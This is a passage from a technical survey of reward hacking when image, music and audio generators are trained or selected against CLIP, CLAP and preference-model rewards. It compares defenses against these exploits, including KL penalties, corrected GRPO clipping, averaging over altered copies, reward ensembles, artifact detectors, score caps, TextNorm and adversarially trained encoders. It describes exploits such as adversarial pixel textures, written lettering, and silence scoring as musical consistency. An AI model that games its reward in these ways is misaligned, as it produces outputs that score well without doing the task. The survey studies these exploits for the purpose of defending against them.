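|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| *GARDO* without the diversity term | 0.95 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| *GARDO* | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

HPSv3, a model of human preferences, and the CLIP score were used here only for evaluation, not for training. *GARDO* matched the reward of the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 score ended slightly below the original model's, while the ordinary penalty raised that score. With DiffusionNFT, *GARDO* reached 0.95 in 400 steps and improved HPSv3, but diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6. On the counting task, it equaled the unpenalized run on the trained prompts and got 38 percent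 of the ten-object prompts right, the best result of any version.

Resetting the reference removes the penalty for all earlier drift. If training reaches the optimum before every reset, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(s/β) again, so five rounds at β = 0.1 end at the same point as one round at β = 0.02. In the worked example, the share of exploits would rise from 0.7 to 69 percent, although each round looks cautious on its own. Real training covers only part of that distance between resets, but anyone who resets the reference should still keep a copy of the original model and measure the total drift from it.

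The resets are therefore safe only if the selective penalty applies to the exploits, which depends on the two other models. The aesthetic predictor is built on CLIP's features. With a CLIP reward, an exploit that also scores well on that predictor would get a lower U and could avoid the penalty, so a developer should choose comparison models that don't share the reward's image network.

### Clipping that does not limit updates

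GRPO also restrains training by clipping ρ, the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains, only the KL penalty keeps the generator close to the original model. If every update uses freshly generated images, ρ is always 1, so clipping has no effect and the penalty is the only restraint.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that clipping often fails even when a program reuses images for several updates. For above-average images, clipping is supposed to stop an update once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. In a flow model, the logarithm of the ratio is

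log ρ = −‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²Δt) − (Δμ · z)/(σ√Δt),

where Δμ is the difference between the old and new means of the step and z is the random noise drawn at that step. The second term averages out to zero, but the first is always negative, so it pushes the ratio down.

Suppose an update shifts each of an image's 65,536 latent numbers by 2 percent of the step's noise, and log ρ is averaged over all of them. The random parts mostly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.00008, but its mean is still 0.0002 below zero. With a clip range of 0.0001, about nine in ten ratios fall below the lower limit and almost none exceed the upper one. Clipping then holds back updates that make low-scoring images less likely, but not those that make high-scoring images more likely.

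The measurements fit this account. In training with the method of Liu and colleagues, no ratios exceeded the upper limit, while many fell below the lower one at the last denoising step. *GRPO-Guard* removes the negative term and rescales the rest so that one clip range suits every step. It also makes the steps' influence more even, reducing the difference between their gradients from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5.

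Wang and colleagues trained with and without this correction, using no KL penalty in either case. They measured image quality by averaging scores from three preference models, on a scale where the original model scores 1.00.

| Generator and reward | Reward, ordinary clipping | Reward, corrected | Quality, ordinary clipping | Quality, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, object checks | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
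| Stable Diffusion 3.5, written text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, object checks | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, written text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The rewards in each row are nearly equal, so the better quality does not come from optimizing less. People also preferred the corrected version, both for image quality and overall, when they compared 100 pairs of images for each of two rewards, object checks and written text. Average quality scores can still miss major flaws. In the PickScore row, quality rose even with ordinary clipping, but that generator drew nearly the same face for every random seed and distorted people's bodies.

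For object checks on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction prevented only about a third of the loss in quality. The ImageReward score in that run ended 18 percent below the original model's, whereas in Liu and colleagues' run with the KL penalty it ended 18 percent above. The two teams used different test prompts and training lengths, so the results are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to replace the penalty with better clipping.

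Wang and colleagues call the faulty clipping the root cause of the overoptimization they observed. This seems too strong, because quality still fell on one reward after they repaired the clipping, and they acknowledge that their method cannot remove reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

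## Averaging over altered copies and several models

Besides stopping early or penalizing drift, a developer can change the reward itself so that fewer outputs can exploit it. The simplest change is to score many altered copies of each output and average the results. Other options are to average scores from several models or to combine rewards that measure different things.

### One model, many altered copies

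In *FuseDream*, Liu and colleagues replaced the CLIP score with its average over random alterations of the image. For an image x and a prompt c,

AugCLIP(x, c) = E[CLIP score(x′, c)],

where x′ is a copy of x that the program has randomly recolored, shifted, resized or partly covered with a blank patch. In practice, the program draws a number of copies at each step and uses their mean.

The earlier pixel example shows why a fragile texture fails under this average. There, changing each of an image's 150,528 color values by one brightness level, up or down according to its gradient, raised the score by 0.15. If the program shifts the picture by a few pixels, the changes match the signs of the gradients only by chance, so the gain in the shifted copy is close to zero.

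The optimizer can still search for a texture that raises the score in many copies at once, but each color value can only go up or down, and the direction that raises the score differs between copies. If these directions are independent and the program averages over 32 copies, the average gradient is about 14 percent as large as that of a single copy. The largest gain from a change of one brightness level then falls from 0.15 to 0.021, and quadrupling the number of copies halves it. A change that makes an animal look more like a cat raises the score in nearly every copy, so it keeps its full gain.

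Adding random noise to the copies doesn't have this effect, because the texture stays in place. In the same approximation, the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, and the texture's gain remains 0.15. This may be why *Ensemble everything everywhere* reports only a hint of structure when noise was the only alteration.

Liu and colleagues add that CLIP was trained on pictures with many different colors and framings, so the alterations should do little harm to its accuracy. In their tests, AugCLIP withstood the one-step attack that had raised a photograph's plain score. Optimizing AugCLIP also raised the plain score, but optimizing the plain score did not raise AugCLIP in the same way. A developer who trains on the plain score can therefore use AugCLIP as a check, because a rise in only the plain score probably comes from fragile textures.

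Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model could pick an image's caption out of 100 candidates. They used CLIP and an independent retrieval model:

| Images | CLIP picks the right caption | Independent model picks the right caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep (CLIP and BigGAN) | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| *FuseDream* | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| DM-GAN | 65.5% | 91.9% |

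BigSleep is an earlier program that also searches for BigGAN images with high CLIP scores. Its images did better than real photographs when CLIP matched them to captions and far worse when the independent model did. DM-GAN has the opposite pattern because its developers trained it to do well on the independent model. *FuseDream* came close to real photographs on the independent model, although CLIP still overrated its images. Besides averaging, *FuseDream* improves the search by starting from the best of 10,000 random latent codes and optimizing a mixture of them.

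In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), averaging over 32 altered copies for 1,000 steps without a GAN gave interpretable images even with ordinary CLIP, although an adversarially trained CLIP gave clearer ones with less fine noise. Frans and colleagues also optimized raw pixels using altered copies, but their shorter run produced only incoherent textures, so the details of the procedure seem to matter.

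Averaging does little against faults that survive the alterations. Lettering remains readable after a small shift or color change, and an animal with too many legs still has too many in most copies. Some alterations also remove information that the prompt depends on. If the program mirrors half of the copies, a picture and its mirror image get the same average score, so the reward cannot favor "a cat to the left of a dog" over the reverse. Cropping may leave only three of five apples in view.

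### What VQGAN-CLIP's ratings say about averaging

*VQGAN-CLIP* takes random crops of the image and alters them by flipping, tilting, recoloring or adding noise. Crowson and colleagues introduced these altered copies mainly because gradients from a single image were erratic. They knew a crop could cut out an important object but found that this caused no problems in practice.

The system's human ratings are often the best-known evidence for this approach. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the image matches the prompt, the averages were:

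| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| *VQGAN-CLIP* | 4.6 |
| GLIDE with CLIP guidance | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE with classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |

*VQGAN-CLIP* beat CLIP-guided GLIDE on 11 of the 12 prompts. But the team chose the prompts from their experience with such models, and they do not state how many people rated the images. They used the small GLIDE models that OpenAI released, which were trained on filtered data, not the 3.5-billion-parameter model that Nichol and colleagues tested. The two kinds of guidance also ranked in the opposite order to what Nichol and colleagues found, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the prompts and the model version.

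The ratings show that optimizing an averaged CLIP score can give images that people find faithful. They don't show how much the averaging contributed, because none of the four rated systems was *VQGAN-CLIP* without the altered copies. Crowson and colleagues illustrate the effect of the alterations only with example pictures. In these, tilting and stretching the copies reduced clutter and duplicated objects, changing their perspective made the geometry more consistent, and adding noise separated the foreground from the background.

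### Altered copies and pairs of CLIP models in 3D

Lee and Chang made a more systematic comparison when they generated 3D objects with CLIP as the only guide. They tested three kinds of alteration on a grid that stores color and density directly:

| Alterations | Typical result |
|---|---|
| None | Noise with no coherent object |
| Color changes, shifts and blank patches | Textures on scattered points |
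| Random backgrounds | A compact, connected object |
| Both of these | Objects that match the prompt more clearly |
| Both, plus random changes of perspective | Fewer stray textures behind an apple tree, but an overly smooth plate of food |

Random backgrounds probably help because they show through a thin haze, changing how it looks in every copy, but not through a solid object. With all three alterations, the program usually scored 64 copies per step.

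When Lee and Chang used the alterations without a term that pulls matter into a sphere, the grid stayed empty because the gradients were close to zero. They suspect that alterations make the score more discontinuous, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that averaging makes it smoother. Another possible explanation is that a nearly empty scene shows little except the random background, so the gradients from different copies cancel. The spherical term gave the optimization some initial matter to shape, and the program switched it off after about half of the steps.

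Lee and Chang then combined CLIP models. The largest, ViT-L/14, had produced noisy and incoherent objects by itself. Pairing it with ViT-B/32 or ViT-B/16 made the objects coherent, often with finer detail than a smaller model produced alone, as in a vase of flowers and a bonsai plant. But a pizza lost detail, perhaps because the two models scored different pictures of it highly.

The objective used only the smaller model's score for the first 5,000 of 15,000 steps, then added half of the larger model's score. Optimizing against the smaller model had already produced a rough object by then, so the good results may come as much from this better starting point as from combining the scores. A run that used both scores from the start would separate the two explanations.

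Lee and Chang judged both the alterations and the model pairs by eye, on a handful of prompts. Their retrieval test on 153 prompts compared ways of representing the object, not the alterations or the model pairs. The pairs also needed more memory. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 together used 33 gigabytes, compared with 21 for ViT-L/14 alone.

### Combining the scores of several models

With m models that give an output the scores s₁ to s_m, the simplest ensemble reward is the mean,

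s̄ = (s₁ + … + s_m) / m.

A more cautious reward subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R = s̄ − λ · (1/m) Σ_k (s_k − s̄)²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty and the term after it is the variance of the scores. The penalty relies on the idea that an exploit usually fools some models more than others.

Suppose that two models score an exploit and a faithful output on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Output | Scores | Mean | Variance | R with λ = 1 | R with λ = 2 |
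|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.99 and 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.0144 | 0.8556 | 0.8412 |
| Faithful | 0.86 and 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.0001 | 0.8499 | 0.8498 |

The exploit has a higher mean score than the faithful output and ranks first with a penalty weight of 1, but it ranks second with a weight of 2. The ranking changes at a weight of λ = 0.02/0.0143, or about 1.4. Ranking each output by the lower of its two scores would also favor the faithful output, by 0.84 to 0.75.

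The right weight depends on the scale of the scores. If all the differences were a tenth as large, as they may be with raw CLIP scores, the gap between the means would shrink by a factor of 10 and the variances by a factor of 100. The order would then change only at λ = 14. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the scores. A weight of 0.2 would then be enough to change the order in the example.

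The models also need a common zero point. If one CLIP model always scores 0.10 higher than another, an exploit that raises only the second model's score by 0.10 makes the two agree perfectly, which lowers the penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the same problem with taking the median or minimum of language reward models. They trained their models to keep each pair's rewards centered near zero. With CLIP models, a developer can standardize each model's scores using their mean and standard deviation on ordinary images.

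Even with suitable scales, the variance measures disagreement, not error. It penalizes a correct picture of something unusual that only one of the models recognizes. If an exploit scores 0.99 and 0.97, its variance is the same as the faithful output's, so its higher mean ranks it above the faithful output whatever weight the variance is given.

Averaging works well together with a KL penalty. In the earlier worked example with β = 0.02, an exploit scored 0.13 higher than a faithful picture, and training to convergence multiplied its relative frequency by 665. Suppose the developer averages in a second model that gives both pictures the same score. The exploit's advantage falls to 0.065, and training multiplies its relative frequency by only about 26, the square root of 665. Faithful pictures, which began 300 times as common as exploits, would still be about 12 times as common after training,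 instead of becoming the minority.

### Shared training data and shared errors

Averaging removes the errors that the models make independently, but not the ones they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for training with a KL penalty in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If the errors are unbiased and independent, the result of training on the average reward approaches that of training on the true reward as more rewards are added, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

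The formula for noisy scores from Gao and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the true quality has a variance of 1 and each model's error has a variance of 3. In one case the errors are independent. In the other, two thirds of the error variance is common to all the models. The share of the apparent gain that is real is then:

| Models averaged | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
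|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 5 | 63% | 31% |
| 100 | 97% | 33% |

With mostly shared errors, a hundred models are hardly better than two.

CLIP models probably share many errors, because similar training data rewarded the same shortcuts, such as reading lettering and ignoring word order. Training on a different dataset may not remove these errors. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter OpenCLIP's training data, so OpenCLIP may have inherited some of that model's errors.

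Eisenstein and colleagues used language models to measure the effect of shared pretraining. They pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on human preferences. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when one was used to select the best of several outputs, models from other pretraining runs scored the selected outputs much lower than models from the same run did. When two reward models from different runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

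Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members shared one. But language models trained on these ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was summary quality. In each case, all five reward models gave high scores to the same fault, so averaging did not remove it. For CLIP, this suggests that models trained separately on different data would work better together than slightly altered copies of one model.

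The same concern applies to audio. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) found in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* that audio built to mislead several public CLAP models also misled other systems from the CLAP family, including some that share no parameters with those models.

Ensembles can still help when the models differ enough, and Kim and colleagues report a gain from using one in TextNorm, their corrected reward.

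### Combining different kinds of reward

Instead of averaging similar models, a developer can combine rewards that measure different things. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1 billion parameters, on four rewards:

- HPS, the CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences
- an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
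- HPS and the object detector together

Plain CLIP was not among the rewards, so the experiments concern it only indirectly, through HPS.

During training, the team tracked eight measures. HPS, PickScore, an aesthetic score and DeQA reflect attractiveness and technical quality. The object detector, ORM and VQAScore, which is based on questions about the image, reflect how well the image matches the prompt. UnifiedReward covers both.

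Training on a single reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the object detector's and ORM's scores. Training on the object detector or ORM did the reverse, and it also lowered DeQA and led to simpler scenes centered on one object. No reward consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward.

The combination of HPS and the object detector gave steadier and more moderate gains. However, the images were still oversaturated, because the training continued to favor the increase in HPS. The distorted and duplicated objects remained as well. The test on 202 pairs of clean and defective images shows why neither reward could correct the other:

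| Reward | Favored the clean image | Tie | Favored the defective image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Artifact detector | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS, DeQA, MANIQA and the aesthetic score performed at or below chance. ORM and the object detector usually gave both images the same score, but when they scored one image higher, they were right about three quarters of the time. They therefore mostly fail to detect the defects, and adding them to HPS does little to steer the generator away from those defects.

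### An added artifact detector

The last row of the table is a reward that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. They ask Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

They improved only the question, without training the model itself. A program started with a plain one-sentence version and collected labeled images that the model had judged wrongly. It had a language model analyze the errors and rewrite the question, then kept the versions that best separated clean from defective images. This took only about 200 labeled images. The final question covers irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

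The artifact detector favored the clean image in 80 percent of the pairs. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the images used for tuning were separate from the 202 pairs, so this figure may be too high.

The better test is what happens when the artifact detector becomes part of the reward. Hong and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro and had GPT-4o rate the images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. Each cell gives the rating without and with the artifact detector:

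| Reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

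HPS and the object detector each reduced realism when used alone, but together they slightly improved it and raised consistency more than either did separately. This is good evidence that combining different rewards can partly correct their individual errors.

The artifact detector improved realism in every row. HPS with the artifact detector scored 0.66, compared with 0.59 for T2I-R1 without it. T2I-R1 is an existing combination of HPS, the object detector, ORM and a question-answering model, so adding one reward that covered artifacts to HPS improved realism more than adding three that did not.

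The tradeoff was a lower aesthetic rating in most rows, with the largest drops where HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to less exaggerated color. On the smaller generator, every individual reward improved realism even without the artifact detector, so HPS reduced realism only in the stronger model, which was more realistic to begin with.

The ratings come from other models, not people. The artifact detector may become easier to exploit with longer training, since it misjudged 39 of the 202 pairs. A developer who adds it to a CLIP reward should have people check for defects it misses.

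### CLAP combined with other audio rewards

In audio, the main difficulty is often scale. *SCORE* selects clips by both their CLAP score and a predicted production quality. CLAP scores lie between 0 and 1 and quality scores between 0 and 10, so simply adding them would let quality dominate. The method first standardizes each score,

z = (score − μ) / σ,

using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on the training data, and then calculates

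reward = α · z_CLAP + (1 − α) · z_quality.

For example, if the standard deviations were 0.1 for CLAP and 0.8 for quality, scoring one standard deviation above average would add only 0.1 to a plain sum for CLAP but 0.8 for quality. After standardizing, it would add 1 for either score, and the developer would use α to set how much each score counts.

The team tested this on EzAudio, a text-to-audio generator, using best-of-n and an evolutionary search that copies and slightly changes promising clips during sampling. An audio-language model that was not used for selection estimated the probability that each clip contained what the prompt described.

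| Selection | CLAP score | Judge | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 90.1% | 5.73 |
| Best-of-n, CLAP only | 0.72 | 91.6% | 5.81 |
| Best-of-n, quality only | 0.67 | 89.5% | 6.32 |
| Best-of-n, both (α = 0.5) | 0.71 | 91.4% | 6.21 |
| Search, both (α = 0.5) | 0.72 | 91.6% | 6.34 |
| Search, both (α = 0.75) | 0.74 | 92.4% | 6.09 |

In best-of-n, combining the rewards gave nearly the same match as CLAP alone and much better predicted quality. Selecting by CLAP alone did not do worse on the judge's score, so this experiment shows no exploitation of CLAP for the second reward to prevent. The developers see reward hacking in the quality-only row, where the CLAP score rose and the judge's score fell, but that fall is weak evidence because it is about as large as the variation between random seeds. All the measures were automatic, and two of them were also used as rewards.

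Training puts more pressure on a reward than selection does. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained music generators with preference optimization on three rewards: the CLAP score, predicted production quality and a measure of musical consistency. The consistency score comes from HuBERT, a network that learned to predict hidden parts of recordings, and is high when the music follows patterns that the network recognizes clearly. The team noticed that silence and noise could also get very high consistency scores, so they excluded clips above a certain value before training could reinforce this exploit.

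They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and kept only pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three rewards. The winner's lead had to be in the top 5 percent of all differences on one reward and at least the median difference on the other two. This prevents a clip from winning if it raises its CLAP score at the expense of quality or consistency, but a clip that exploits CLAP without losing on the other two rewards can still win.

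On prompts similar to the training data, the results were:

| Rewards | CLAP score | Predicted quality | Variation in tempo (lower is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.33 | 7.58 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| CLAP | 0.38 | 7.80 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| CLAP and quality | 0.35 | 8.33 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 0.37 | 8.26 | 6.00 | 1.76 |
| All three, without the rule for pairs | 0.37 | 7.99 | 6.84 | 0.76 |

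Training on CLAP alone made the tempo less steady, which the CLAP score apparently does not reflect. Adding the consistency reward corrected this, but the full method also adds a description of the desired reward values to the prompt. Without these descriptions, the variation in tempo was 7.30, so they account for much of the improvement. The rule for pairs improved quality and rhythm but worsened the Fréchet distance from 0.76 to 1.76.

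Ziv and colleagues ran a human comparison using 100 prompts, with five ratings per pair. People preferred the trained 400-million-parameter generator to its original model by 25 percentage points overall and by 24 points on the match with the prompt. Yet on MusicCaps, the public source of these prompts, the CLAP score had fallen slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28, and the Fréchet distance had risen from 2.70 to 6.47. A developer who relied on these two measures would have rejected the generator that people preferred. People also preferred the trained version of a larger generator overall, but saw no clear difference in the match with the prompt.

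The listeners judged only the complete system, so their preference does not show what each reward contributed. Still, the automatic results agree with those of Gu and colleagues, who avoided the damage from a CLAP-only reward by adding two measures of similarity to real audio. In both cases, the added rewards helped with things that the CLAP score does not measure, and that several versions of CLAP combined probably would not have measured either.

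## Correcting or replacing the similarity score

The remedies described so far leave the scoring models unchanged. A developer can also change how a similarity score becomes a reward, retrain the network that calculates the score, or replace that network with a different kind of model.

### A cap on the similarity score

The simplest change is to stop rewarding similarity above a chosen level. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for Promptist, a language model that rewrites a user's prompt so that Stable Diffusion produces a more attractive picture. They trained it with reinforcement learning, and the similarity part of the reward is

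min(20 × CLIP score − 5.6, 0).

Promptist, which rewrites users' prompts for image generators, caps the CLIP similarity term in its reward. The term is −0.4 at a CLIP score of 0.26, reaches zero at 0.28, and stays at zero for higher scores. The rest of the reward is the gain in predicted aesthetic score over pictures made from the original prompt, minus a KL penalty. The CLIP score compares each picture with the original prompt, so Promptist cannot gain by switching to a prompt that is easier to match.

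Capping the score prevents most of the exploits in the earlier example with invented numbers, where training at β = 0.02 made 69 percent of the pictures exploits. If the developer caps the score at 0.28, exploits score no higher than faithful pictures and stay 300 times rarer. The optimum is then 89 percent faithful pictures, 10 percent pictures with a missing object and 0.3 percent exploits.

A capped reward no longer distinguishes between pictures that score above the cap. If the picture with the missing object had scored 0.29 instead of 0.22, capped training would have left it at 70 percent. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a good image for the prompt "an apple and a deer" has a CLIP score of 0.379 and a bad one 0.360. A cap at 0.28 would give both images the same reward and so remove a correct ranking. It would also remove the wrong ranking for "a book and a teddy bear", so losing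 the ranking matters only where CLIP ranks images reliably.

A cap does not block exploits below it either. Lettering that lifts a poor picture from 0.22 to 0.28 still earns the full reward.

On real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, Promptist raised the aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26 while the CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.26. This trade increases the total reward, because a drop of 0.02 below the cap lowers it by only 0.4 and the aesthetic gain adds 0.79. Hao and colleagues consider pictures with a CLIP score of about 0.26 relevant enough, and prompts people had improved by hand also averaged 0.26. A developer who wants similarity to stay at the cap needs a factor larger than 20.

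Once similarity reaches its cap, the optimizer concentrates on the rest of the reward. In Promptist, long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, especially when the user's prompt was short, so the maximum length was varied at random during training. The main comparisons all use the capped term, so they don't show how much the cap contributed. Promptist also changes only the wording of the prompt, which gives it little opportunity to produce adversarial textures with or without the cap.

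The right cap depends on the CLIP version and the prompt. A developer could set it for each prompt from the scores of images that people have judged to be good matches. With GRPO, if every output in a group reaches the cap, they all get the same similarity reward, so only the other rewards affect the update.

### Comparing the prompt with near misses

A plain similarity score doesn't take into account how well the same picture fits other texts. Kim and colleagues correct for this with TextNorm, which compares the prompt c₀ with m alternatives, c₁ to c_m, that are similar in wording but different in meaning. For a picture x,

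TextNorm(x, c₀) = exp(s(x, c₀)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(x, c_j)/τ),

where s is the original score, the sum runs from j = 0 to m, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. CLIP's training uses the same softmax, but with mostly unrelated texts. For "a photo of two dogs", TextNorm could use "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats".

With a temperature of 0.01, the correction can reverse a ranking:

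| Picture | Score for the prompt | Scores for two near misses | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 and 0.32 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.27 and 0.26 | 0.99 |

Picture A has the higher plain score, but it fits the wrong texts almost as well. At a temperature of 0.1, the values would be 0.37 for picture A and 0.46 for picture B, so B's would still be higher, but by much less.

TextNorm cancels out anything that raises the score for all the texts equally. This should help against the master images of Freiberger and colleagues, which score highly on many captions at once. An image that scores equally on ten artwork titles gets only 0.1 for each. TextNorm also levels off near 1, so it has a built-in cap.

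The formula also has weaknesses. A picture that scores 0.25 for the prompt and 0.20 for both near misses gets a corrected score of 0.99, although it may fit none of them well. Lettering in the picture can still raise the score, because the written word "two" fits "two dogs" better than "three dogs". And if the near miss only swaps the positions of two objects, CLIP gives both texts nearly the same score whatever the picture shows, so the formula can't correct for wrong positions.

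For simple prompts, the team generated the near misses by rule, for example by changing the number of objects. For other prompts, they gave a language model examples of common failures, such as wrong objects, colors, materials or positions, and had it write the near misses. The amount of extra computation depends on the scoring model. CLIP can use one image vector for all the texts, whereas ImageReward processes image and text together and has to run again for each text.

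### What TextNorm achieved

Kim and colleagues tested TextNorm on TIA2, the benchmark they built from 550 prompts and 27,500 images. It has 150 counting prompts, 300 prompts that combine two objects, and 100 varied prompts from existing collections. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a reward scores a randomly chosen good image above a bad one for the same prompt:

| Prompts | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
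|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Counting | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Two objects | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The TextNorm column combines corrected versions of ImageReward and PickScore, not CLIP. TextNorm improves most on counting, where near-miss prompts are easy to write and plain CLIP does worst.

Further tests started from PickScore alone, which had an average AUROC of 0.764. Correcting it with near-miss texts from a language model raised this to 0.780. Adding a second model to form the ensemble, with its penalty for disagreement, raised it to 0.822, so most of the gain came from this step. Using random texts instead of near misses lowered the AUROC to 0.641, well below the uncorrected score. This is probably because the ranking then depends partly on how well each picture happens to fit unrelated texts.

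The team tuned the temperature and the disagreement penalty on the same benchmark, though only lightly, so the figures may be slightly too high.

A better test of a corrected reward is whether it improves a generator. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts and had three people compare 60 sets of four images from each pair of models. With supervised fine-tuning on selected images, the model trained with TextNorm, their corrected reward, won on prompt match about twice as often as it lost, and its image quality was similar or slightly better. With reinforcement learning, prompt match improved more but image quality fell.

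The labels behind TextNorm mainly reflect how well an image matches its prompt, so a developer who uses TextNorm with reinforcement learning still needs a KL penalty or a separate reward for image quality.

These experiments give no direct result for a corrected CLIP or CLAP score. For audio, near misses that omit or replace one event look more promising than those that reverse the order of events, because CLAP can often detect a missing event but is close to chance at judging their order.

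### Training the encoder on attacks

Capping and TextNorm leave the network's gradients as they are. Ganz and Elad instead changed the network, by fine-tuning CLIP on images altered to mislead it. For each image x with caption t, an attack searches for the small change δ that most reduces their similarity. Training then adjusts the image network's weights θ to restore it:

min_θ Σ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), g(t)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.5.

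Here L is CLIP's contrastive loss, and f_θ and g are its image and text networks. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, a change of this size is about one brightness level per color value, as in the earlier example where such a change raised the score by 0.15. The team chose a small limit because stronger attacks might have made CLIP forget much of what it had learned.

The attack takes five gradient steps per training batch. The team kept the text network fixed and fine-tuned the image network's 88 million weights on eight A40 GPUs, a small effort compared with training CLIP from scratch.

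They tested the resulting model, CLIPAG, in *CLIPDraw*, the program that draws with curves. Two other CLIP models then tried to pick the right prompt for each drawing out of 100:

| Model guiding the drawing | Altered copies | First CLIP model picks the right prompt | Second CLIP model picks the right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
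| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Drawings made with ordinary CLIP did no better than chance unless the similarity score was averaged over altered copies of each drawing. This averaging needs no retraining. CLIPAG also helped a great deal, but less than averaging did, and combining the two worked best.

CLIPAG can also turn raw pixels into recognizable pictures without a generator, using altered copies of the image and a rough colored starting point. On 100 photo captions, these pictures averaged 36.8 out of a maximum of 100 when scored by a separate CLIP model, against 33.4 for pictures from *VQGAN-CLIP* with ordinary CLIP. On a larger set, however, the Fréchet distance between CLIPAG's pictures and real photographs was 42.3, compared with 12.2 for GLIDE. Many of CLIPAG's pictures look like cartoons, which may explain part of the distance.

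Some of the pictures also contain attempts to spell words from the caption, such as "fiesta" and "tower". A change of one brightness level per color value is far too small to write a word, so training on such changes does little to discourage lettering.

### Training the encoder on its own exploits

In a later paper, Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, added images made to exploit the score. Their method, CLIP-JEM, starts from random pixels and optimizes them for 50 steps to raise the current model's score for a caption. Training then lowers the scores of these images and raises those of the real image-caption pairs. The full loss is

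L = L_attack + 0.1 · L_exploit,

where L_attack is the loss on attacked photographs, as in CLIPAG, and L_exploit is the loss on the optimized images.

Freiberger and colleagues trained CLIP on exploits, but a new search found others. CLIP-JEM keeps generating exploits against the current weights, so it can train on new ones as they appear.

The team then generated pictures for 30,000 photo captions by optimizing pixels directly:

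| Model | Altered copies | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, large | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
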